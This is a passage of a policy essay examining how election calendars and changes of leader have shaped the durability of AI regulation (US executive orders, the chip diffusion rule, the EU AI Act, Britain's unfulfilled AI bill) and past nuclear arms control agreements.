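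The reporting requirement ended with the order. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but never finished it. More of the work that agencies had completed survived. NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI remained available, and the National Science Foundation kept running a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power. In April 2025, the White House replaced Biden's instructions on how agencies use AI, but kept chief AI officers, public inventories of AI systems and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

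The inventories were unusually well established. Trump himself had first ordered them in December 2020, a month after losing the election, and Biden left the order in force because he agreed with it. Congress then wrote the requirement into the defence authorisation act during the lame-duck session of December 2022.

The next president will inherit many executive orders. Trump had issued 292 in his second term by 22 October 2026, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*.

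### The AI chip diffusion rule

Biden's administration released a more ambitious AI measure, the Commerce Department's diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, one week before it left office. The rule would have let close allies buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept rivals such as China shut out. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to copy the model.

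Commerce gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, attacked it immediately. Chip companies had four months to press a new administration before they had to change anything. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

Trump's officials did not need Congress to drop the rule. The law exempts export controls from most of the usual public comment procedure, which had helped Biden's officials issue the rule quickly and made it equally easy to drop. Trump's officials also had a reason to avoid the Congressional Review Act, because if Congress had used it to disapprove the rule, they could not have written a substantially similar one.

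If the Commerce Department had finished the rule in early 2024, companies would have had a year to build licensing systems and plan data centres around the limits. That would have made the rule harder to remove, but opponents such as Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, would still have wanted it gone.

### The Paris Agreement and a four-year exit

Presidents sometimes try to bind their successors through agreements with other countries. The Paris Agreement on climate change would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, producing at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined. The United States and China joined at the same time in September 2016. Enough others had joined by 5 October for the agreement to take effect on 4 November, four days before Trump won the election.

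The date mattered because a country had to belong to the Paris Agreement for three years before it could give notice of withdrawal, and then wait another year to leave. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw, but the earliest possible exit was 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Biden won that election, and the United States was a member again by 19 February 2021.

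The clause kept the United States in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term but did not make him follow it. Obama had joined by executive agreement because a treaty had little chance in the Senate. For the same reason, American negotiators had insisted that emissions targets not be legally binding, so Trump could abandon the American target at once. The clause gave less protection in his second term because the three-year waiting period after Biden rejoined had already passed. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

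If an AI agreement with the same clause entered into force in late 2028, the next president could not formally withdraw from it until late 2032. Arms control treaties often allow withdrawal on three to six months' notice, so negotiators might struggle to get four years. A long exit period is also much less useful if the agreement lets a member stop complying while it waits to leave.

### What makes a decision durable

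Lowande and Poznansky argue that some decisions last because a successor can reverse the policy but not its results. A president can stop building a border wall, but the miles already built will still stand. The government cannot make declassified information secret again. Presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that moved, released or assigned assets or staff, compared with 30 percent of other orders. In AI policy, a successor can easily cancel a requirement for future reports but would find it hard to take back test results and methods that are already published.

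A statute gives stronger protection, because the filibuster that makes an AI law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. An office also needs money to do its work, and annual funding gives opponents a chance to cut it each year. But neither a statute nor funding guarantees that an office will survive. Trump's administration closed the US Agency for International Development in 2025, although the agency had both a statutory basis and money from Congress.

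To survive, institutions need allies who would notice their loss and have influence with the party in power. Lowande and Poznansky cite Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice as one that outlasted Republican presidents who opposed the work. But its supporters were mostly people whose votes and money Trump didn't need, and he revoked it in January 2025, a year after their article appeared.

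Companies that have already complied can be more useful allies. Near the end of its term, the Clinton administration issued new efficiency standards for washing machines, which manufacturers had helped to negotiate, and a rule on workplace injuries, which business groups strongly opposed. In 2001, Bush's administration kept the efficiency standards, but Congress cancelled the injury rule in the first successful use of the Congressional Review Act. A company that has paid for an AI testing programme may likewise prefer that its competitors have to pay for one.

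An international agreement protects a decision from reversal when the country would lose something by leaving. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members did not withdraw their own commitments, so Trump gave up little by going. An AI agreement might be harder to abandon if China could resume a restricted kind of training as soon as the United States did.

The US AI Safety Institute is a useful test of these conditions. The Commerce Department created it within NIST in November 2023 to evaluate advanced models and develop ways of testing them. It seemed an obvious target for reversal in January 2025 because it was closely tied to Biden's order.

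| Condition | The institute's position in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Statute | None. A Senate committee had approved a bill to authorise it, but Congress did not pass the bill. |
| Funding | Congress had allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. |
| Institution with allies | It belonged to NIST, founded in 1901. More than 60 companies, universities and other groups had asked Congress to make it permanent. |
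| Companies already taking part | OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. |
| Foreign reciprocity | It had tested models with its British counterpart and joined a network of similar bodies, with no binding duties. |

No statute established the institute, and it had very little money, but it survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission to concentrating on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assessing foreign AI systems, and opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

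Support from companies probably helped the centre survive, as did its voluntary testing, which gave nobody a strong reason to demand its closure. The new administration could also use the centre's technical staff for its own purposes. Lutnick was free to change the centre's mission because no statute had fixed it. Unless Congress writes the centre's duties into law, the next administration can change them again.

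## How did presidents' terms shape earlier agreements on dangerous technology?

American presidents have tried to limit dangerous technologies by international agreement since 1946. Most of these attempts concerned nuclear weapons. Many of the internal papers are now public, so we can ask how much time each president had left and whether more time would have changed the result.

### The Baruch Plan

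The first attempt at an agreement on nuclear technology failed even though President Harry Truman had plenty of time left in his term. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would have broad rights of inspection. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which alone had atomic bombs, would give them up once this system was running.

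Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls afterwards. Neither government changed its position much after that. Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when three of the commission's twelve members were due to leave. On 30 December ten members voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority made little difference, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

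A shortage of time doesn't explain why the Baruch Plan failed. After the vote, Truman had two years left in his term and then won another, and Stalin ruled until 1953, so the two leaders had about six years to try again. They never came close to an agreement. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, while American leaders would not disarm first. Historians still argue about whether a more lenient proposal would have helped. A present-day campaign for an AI agreement has borrowed the plan's name.

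### Eisenhower runs out of time

In the 1950s governments turned to a narrower goal, a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation probably contributed to one man's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects declassified American papers on the negotiations that followed.

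Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed them, wanted to continue. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. Eisenhower, the first president whom the Twenty-second Amendment barred from running again, had almost 27 months left in office.

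Negotiators lost some of that time to a mistake. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to new data, underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet delegates treated this as a diversion. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but because their work was secret, a review didn't find the error for several years. Until then, the error helped those in Washington who wanted more inspections or no ban at all. Negotiators on AI could lose time in a similar way if they had to use secret evidence to settle whether inspectors would notice a forbidden training run.

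In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed starting with a ban on only atmospheric nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected this and insisted on a complete ban.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons, and would pause those while scientists improved the methods of detection. A summit in Paris on 16 May was to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the pause would last. Eisenhower was in his last year in office, and his officials acknowledged that he could not commit his successor, so he offered a pause of one year and left the next president to decide whether to continue it.

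On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The US government claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, although the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. On 11 May Eisenhower admitted that he had known about the flight but refused to formally apologize, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *U2 Incident*. In Paris, Khrushchev suggested postponing the summit for six to eight months, by which time Americans would have elected a new president, and the meeting collapsed. Dickinson College's *U2 Affair* (2020) quotes the historian George Herring, who concludes that the incident ended any chance of substantive negotiations before the November election.

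With three more years in office, Eisenhower could have waited for the anger to pass, so the shortage of time made the damage harder to repair. But the summit might well have failed anyway. On 27 April, before the U-2 went down, Eisenhower said the most he hoped for from the meeting was an easing of tension, according to Stanford University's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*. Soviet negotiators didn't name a number of inspections until July, when they offered three a year, while the Americans and British wanted 20.

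### Kennedy and the partial ban

John F. Kennedy had a full term ahead of him but at first did no better. In the spring of 1961 his negotiators said they would accept as few as 12 inspections and offered a three-year pause on small underground tests. The Soviet Union did not respond as Kennedy hoped, and it resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which would have needed no inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that the Soviet Union again insisted on a complete ban. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

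The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both leaders more eager to agree on a nuclear test ban. By the end of the year Khrushchev was suggesting two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six if they could agree on how the inspectors would work. They still could not agree on a number. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

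Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June 1963, which Khrushchev praised, and the two governments arranged new talks in Moscow. This time they left out underground tests. That removed the need for inspections inside the Soviet Union, and the negotiators finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

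Kennedy still had 18 months left in his term when negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July 1963. He was more worried about how soon China would have a bomb than about when his term would end, and he hoped the treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop developing one. But China refused to sign, and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

To pass the Senate, the treaty needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to at least accept it. They had argued that only vigorous testing could keep the United States ahead, but agreed to support the treaty after Kennedy accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September 1963. Both leaders' time in office then ended sooner than they probably expected. An assassin killed Kennedy less than two months after he ratified the treaty, and Khrushchev's colleagues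 removed him in October 1964.

### What supporters of a full ban thought of it

Many campaigners welcomed the treaty as a beginning. Linus Pauling, a chemist, had organised a scientists' petition against testing. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture that December, he said historians might one day call the treaty the most important action governments had ever taken, because he expected it to be the first of a series of treaties that would end war.

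Later judgments are more mixed. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with a public health success but also describe a "deeper failure" to achieve the complete ban that its supporters thought necessary to slow the arms race. They argue that the treaty even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who agrees that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because underground tests cost much more.

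Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has not entered into force. The partial ban may have contributed to the delay by dealing with the part of the problem that frightened people most. Parents had worried about radioactive strontium in milk, and explosions deep under the Nevada desert didn't affect them in the same way, so the policy window may have closed because the problem seemed fixed. But *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years*, from Ploughshares, a foundation that supports a complete ban, credits the 1963 treaty with establishing the framework for the 1996 one.

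Kennedy probably could not have got a complete ban in 1963. The two sides could not agree on inspections, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have led the Senate to reject a stricter treaty. Holding out for a complete ban had also delayed a partial one. Khrushchev refused an atmospheric ban in 1959 and accepted a broadly similar one four years later, after the superpowers had tested hundreds more weapons. An American government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s alone may have caused more than 11,000 deaths from cancer in the United States.

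### Reagan's last two years

Ronald Reagan entered his last two years in a weak position. Democrats had won the Senate in November 1986, and that month Americans learned that his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Reagan still completed two major agreements and made some progress on a third.

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that set no limits on the chemicals but called for talks on a protocol to limit them, if possible by 1987. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, supported international limits in 1986. Some of President Reagan's officials fought the limits, but he overruled them, and on 16 September 1987 the United States and 23 other countries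 signed the protocol, which would halve the use of the main chemicals by 1999. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988, and it took effect on 1 January 1989, less than three weeks before Reagan left office.

The end of Reagan's term doesn't seem to have driven the Montreal Protocol. The Vienna meeting had set the timetable, and the ozone hole and DuPont's change of position had made an agreement much easier. The protocol was a compromise, since cutting the chemicals by half would not have saved the ozone layer. But it let a two-thirds majority of members tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main ones completely. The test ban was much harder to extend, because any amendment needed the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In 1988 other countries proposed extending it to underground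 tests, but the United States opposed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*.

Reagan's other success was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1981 Reagan had proposed eliminating most of these missiles. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly reached a much larger agreement, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this condition for intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December, with 13 months of Reagan's presidency left.

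The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, two days before Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Moscow. The summit gave senators a deadline, but with that margin the treaty would almost certainly have passed a month later too. Reagan's long record as an anti-communist probably helped him with conservatives. Gorbachev's concession mattered more, because Reagan had wanted much the same result for six years without getting it.

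Reagan also hoped to sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut the long-range weapons each country aimed at the other. In Reykjavik the leaders had agreed on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. But when Reagan left office, negotiators were still working out how to count and check cruise missiles on ships, what to do about missiles on trucks and trains, and whether the treaty should depend on limits to missile defence.

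Reagan's vice president, George H. W. Bush, succeeded him. Bush paused the START talks for several months to review them, and in September 1989 the Soviet side stopped insisting that a missile-defence agreement come first. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in July 1991, two and a half years after Reagan left office. Reagan could hardly have finished that much work in his last few months, so the end of his term kept him from signing the treaty but probably didn't prevent it. It helped that the next president belonged to the same party, that Gorbachev was still in power, and that the negotiators had a long draft to return to.

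### Clinton loses a vote and leaves a deal unfinished

Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to advance it. Democrats spent two years demanding action. At the end of September 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them a vote within about two weeks, and they accepted.

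Senator Jon Kyl and other opponents already had more than the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. When Clinton's officials realised this, they tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. But the Senate had set the date by unanimous consent, so a few conservatives were able to block the change. Republican leaders also wanted a promise that the treaty wouldn't return before Clinton left office, while Democrats insisted on an exception for extraordinary circumstances. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

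When the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, Clinton had 15 months left in office. His supporters may have accepted a hurried vote because they feared they would not get another, but more time before January 2001 would probably not have won over the 19 additional senators the treaty needed. Many Republicans doubted that inspectors could detect small tests, or that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. The rush did lead the Senate to reject the treaty instead of leaving it pending, and the Senate has still not approved it.

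On 10 October 2000, with 102 days left in Clinton's presidency, a senior North Korean officer, Jo Myong Rok, brought him a letter from the country's leader, Kim Jong Il. 38 North's *No Hostile Intent* (2010) reports that Kim was prepared to stop making, selling and using long-range missiles. Jo invited Clinton to Pyongyang to complete the deal. In return for the missile limits, North Korea would get diplomatic recognition, billions of dollars in aid from the United States and Japan, and the presidential visit, according to an account drawn partly from Clinton's adviser Wendy Sherman and excerpted by the History News Network.

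Secretary of State Madeleine Albright met Kim in Pyongyang two weeks later. In early November, lower-level officials met in Malaysia to work out the details, including a proposal for other countries to launch North Korea's satellites if it gave up its missiles. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that many observers had expected more progress from this meeting. The result of the American election on 7 November was then disputed for five weeks. Sherman later said the dispute had hindered her efforts, according to PJ Media's *Wendy Sherman* (2016). Until it was resolved, Clinton's officials didn't know which incoming team they would have to persuade.

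On 28 December 2000 Clinton announced that he would not go to North Korea. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2000), he said that too little time was left to prepare an agreement, but that there was enough promise for his successor to continue. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that several key issues still needed work (*Clinton Decides Not to Visit North Korea*). Clinton wrote in his memoirs that he also didn't want to be on the other side of the world when he thought he was close to a peace agreement between Israel and the Palestinians.

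George W. Bush reviewed Clinton's North Korea policy, doubted that North Korea would keep its word, and did not take up the missile deal. Bush's father had continued Reagan's START talks, but the North Korean deal had no comparable treaty text, and Bush did not share Clinton's approach. This is the clearest case here of a president running out of time, though we can't tell whether a deal was possible, since Kim Jong Il might have refused the checks that the Americans wanted.

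### New START and the end of a Congress

The original START expired in December 2009, and American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases. Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed a replacement, New START, in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Obama had more than two years left in his term, but his large Senate majority would last only until January because Republicans had gained six seats in the November midterms. The White House had been seeking Kyl's support with a promise of $10 billion more for nuclear weapons facilities, but on 16 November he said he did not think the Senate could finish New START that year. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* quotes a Senate staffer as saying "the price for New START just went up". If Obama waited for the new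 Senate, the committee would have to approve the treaty again, and the treaty's supporters expected a delay of six to twelve months or more. He decided to seek the votes without Kyl.

Republicans objected to deciding New START in a lame-duck session and said they needed more time. Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* points out that senators had already had the treaty for eight months and held more than 20 hearings on it. After eight days of debate, the Senate approved it on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. It was the first arms control treaty the Senate had approved in a lame-duck session, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010).

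Judging by the vote counts, the timing probably mattered a great deal. Thirteen Republicans supported the treaty, and three of them were about to leave the Senate. From January, the Democrats and their independent allies would hold 53 seats. With the ten remaining Republican supporters, they would have 63 votes, four short of the 67 needed if every senator voted. Obama might have found four more among the newcomers and the senators who had just voted no, but they would probably have asked for something in return.

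New START took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it once by up to five. It was therefore due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after a presidential inauguration. Donald Trump's first administration did not seriously pursue arms control with Russia for more than three years, according to Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. It then insisted for a time on including China. In October 2020 Trump's officials claimed that the two countries had agreed in principle to a one-year extension and a freeze on all warheads, but Russia denied this and refused to accept detailed definitions or a plan for checking the freeze.

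Joe Biden had supported an extension during his campaign, so Russia had good reason to wait for the election. Once in office he agreed to the full five years without conditions, which did not require another Senate vote. Russia's parliament approved the extension in less than a day, and the two governments completed it on 3 February. Trump's former negotiator, Marshall Billingslea, complained that the long extension gave away all the American leverage. But Biden had only two weeks before the treaty expired, so he could hardly have negotiated anything more elaborate, and the treaty's limits would have lapsed if he had tried and failed.

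New START expired on 5 February 2026, although Trump had nearly three years left in his second term. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits informally for a year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover Chinese weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators in 2010, welcomed the aim of a better treaty but argued for keeping the old limits for another year (Gottemoeller, 2026, *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*).

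China continued to refuse, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

### Where the calendar decided the outcome

A rough test is to ask whether the same leaders would have reached a different result with another year. The last column of this table gives the most likely answer, though several entries are debatable.

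| Case | Time the president had left | Result | What the calendar did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, December 1946 | 2 years | No agreement | Set the date of the vote |
| Test ban, May 1960 | 8 months | No agreement | Made it harder to recover from the U-2 incident |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, July 1963 | 18 months | Partial ban | Very little |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 16 months | Agreement | Very little; an earlier meeting had set the timetable |
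| INF Treaty, December 1987 | 13 months | Agreement | Very little; a summit set the date of the Senate vote |
| START, mid-1988 | 8 months | Signed by the next president | Delayed the treaty, but probably didn't prevent it |
| Comprehensive test ban, October 1999 | 15 months | Senate rejection | May have encouraged supporters to accept a hurried vote |
| North Korean missiles, October 2000 | 3 months | No agreement | Ended the talks; a deal was still uncertain |
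| New START approval, December 2010 | 2 years, but 2 weeks of the old Congress | Senate approval | Probably decided it |
| New START extension, February 2021 | Nearly 4 years | Five more years | Decided it, through a change of president before the expiry date |
| New START expiry, February 2026 | Nearly 3 years | No limits | Set the date |

Election timing seems to have been decisive when an agreement was nearly finished and the people who had to approve it changed. New START was already complete in both 2010 and 2021, so a few votes or a new president could decide its outcome. In 1946 and 1960, governments still disagreed about what the agreement should contain. If they still disagreed about the contents of an AI agreement in late 2028, the president's position would be more like Eisenhower's in 1960 than Obama's in 2010.

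These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often deadlines matter. They are famous, partly because some ended in a dramatic vote or a cancelled trip. A president who decides in the last year not to open negotiations leaves much less for historians to find, so the list probably misses many failures caused by a shortage of time. It also leaves out agreements that presidents made early in a term, with no deadline near. Ten of the eleven rows concern nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, and three concern the same treaty.

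The table also covers only American presidents' terms. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, while Reagan was trying to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Reagan had almost four years left when Mikhail Gorbachev took over, and without those years he would probably have left office with no arms treaty.

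## How have elections and changes of leader shaped AI law outside the United States?

The European Union elects its parliament every five years on dates known well ahead, but each of its 27 member countries also holds its own elections. A British prime minister can call an election at almost any time within five years, and the governing party can replace its leader without one. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so they are lame ducks in the broad sense throughout their time in office. China's leaders answer to party congresses instead of voters. The EU and South Korea have passed general AI laws. Britain has not, although a government with a large majority had promised binding rules.

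### The European Union's deadline

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few and put duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, since ChatGPT was not released until 19 months later.

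The Commission can only propose a law of this kind, and the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on the text. Voters elect the members of the Parliament directly. The Council consists of ministers from the member governments, and a majority there normally means 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and the Parliament did so in June 2023. Small teams from both then met the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to work out a single text for the two bodies to vote on. The Commission mediates and can offer compromise wording. The country that holds the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, negotiates for the governments. Spain held it in the second half of 2023.

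The next European election was due on 6–9 June 2024. Under the Parliament's rules, its unfinished business lapses at the end of the last session before an election. The new Parliament can continue with a bill, and often does, but some of the negotiators will have gone, and a new Commission may withdraw the proposal. Lawyers and translators also needed time to prepare the text in 24 languages. In practice, the AI Act's negotiators therefore had to agree by about the start of 2024. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023) describes mounting pressure to finish before the election and the change of Commission, and Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) mentions earlier doubts about whether they could.

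### What they conceded on general-purpose models

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that France itself had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have required every developer of a "foundation model", as general-purpose models were then called, to assess and reduce the model's risks before release.

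In late 2023 France changed sides and joined Germany and Italy in a paper that called for voluntary self-regulation. Kraus connects the change to Mistral, a French AI company that had raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and President Emmanuel Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The three countries have about 47 percent of the EU's population, and with any fourth country they could have blocked the whole Act in the Council.

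The Commission then offered a compromise that kept tiered duties but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The law firm warned that failure at the December trilogue could delay the Act considerably or even prevent its adoption. The negotiators met on 27 November but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

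The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators took a break. They reached a tentative compromise on foundation models early on, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. By 7 December the main obstacle was which police uses of AI to ban, according to the journalist Baccini (2023). The negotiators resumed on 8 December and finished around midnight. If they had failed, the law would have been delayed into 2024 and possibly until after the election, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023).

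Under the deal, all developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, respect copyright and disclose information about their training data, as the law firm Wikborg Rein summarises. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

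In the compromise, the Parliament gave up safety duties for most general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy accepted binding rules. Some self-regulation survived, because a developer can show compliance by following a code of practice that companies helped to shape. The compromise did fairly little to weaken the rules for the few frontier models that most worry AI safety advocates. The Parliament arguably lost more on facial recognition. It had wanted to ban the police from using it live in public places, but the final Act allows this for certain offences under judicial control.

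Thierry Breton, who took part in the talks as the commissioner in charge of the file, published *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023) the same night. He wrote that the final round had lasted 37 hours, which he took as a sign of the "vibrancy of our democracy". His account was celebratory and didn't describe what each side had traded. The timing suggests that the deadline pushed both sides to compromise. Negotiators who had made no progress on 27 November agreed on foundation models within ten days, although the economic arguments had not changed.

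Morgan Lewis' *Compromise reached on EU AI Act* (2023) noted that the Act still had no final text and that many key details would have to wait for the first quarter of 2024. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council adopted it on 21 May, 16 days before voting began in the European Parliament election. Only formalities remained after the election. Officials signed the Act on 13 June and published it in July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

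In September 2022 the Commission proposed another AI law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation in court. The Parliament and Council had not agreed on it by the European election in June 2024, and the new Commission withdrew it in the first half of 2025. The comparison with the AI Act is only rough, because the directive was much less advanced and France had questioned it well before the American election of 2024. But it shows that a proposal can fail after a European election without anyone voting it down.

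### From proposal to enforcement

The AI Act's duties take effect in stages to give companies and regulators time to prepare. The table shows the years since the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021.

| Date | Event | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | 2.6 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses apply | 3.8 |
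| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 5.3 |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for most high-risk uses apply | 6.6 (originally 5.3) |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties apply for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 7.3 (originally 6.3) |

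The two postponements come from an amending law called the Omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Kraus notes that Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause to the Act earlier that year and that the Trump administration was lobbying against its implementation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

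This time the AI Act itself set the deadline, because most high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026 without an amendment. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the original Act took 39 months. A fixed date evidently helps people who want to postpone a duty as much as people who want to create one.

Long transition periods also carry a political risk. Politicians approved the high-risk rules in spring 2024, but the rules were due to start under a Parliament and Commission that had not yet taken office and could change the date. The duties for general-purpose models had a shorter transition period and began on time. Both high-risk dates now fall before the next European election, in mid-2029, but lawmakers could move them again.

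### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their new models. Sunak had to hold an election by January 2025 and was roughly 20 points behind in the polls. A summit suited his position because he could complete it in months without passing a law. He had said beforehand that he would not rush to regulate. He also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. On 22 May 2024, the last day of a follow-up summit in Seoul, he called an election for 4 July, which he lost.

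Britain's Labour Party won election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). But the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's planned laws for the coming session of Parliament, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that a draft bill was due by the end of that year, but none appeared.

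The government had the votes to pass a bill, as Labour still held 403 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2026. Britain has no presidential veto and no filibuster, and by convention the unelected House of Lords doesn't block a manifesto promise. American presidents almost never face so few obstacles to passing a bill.

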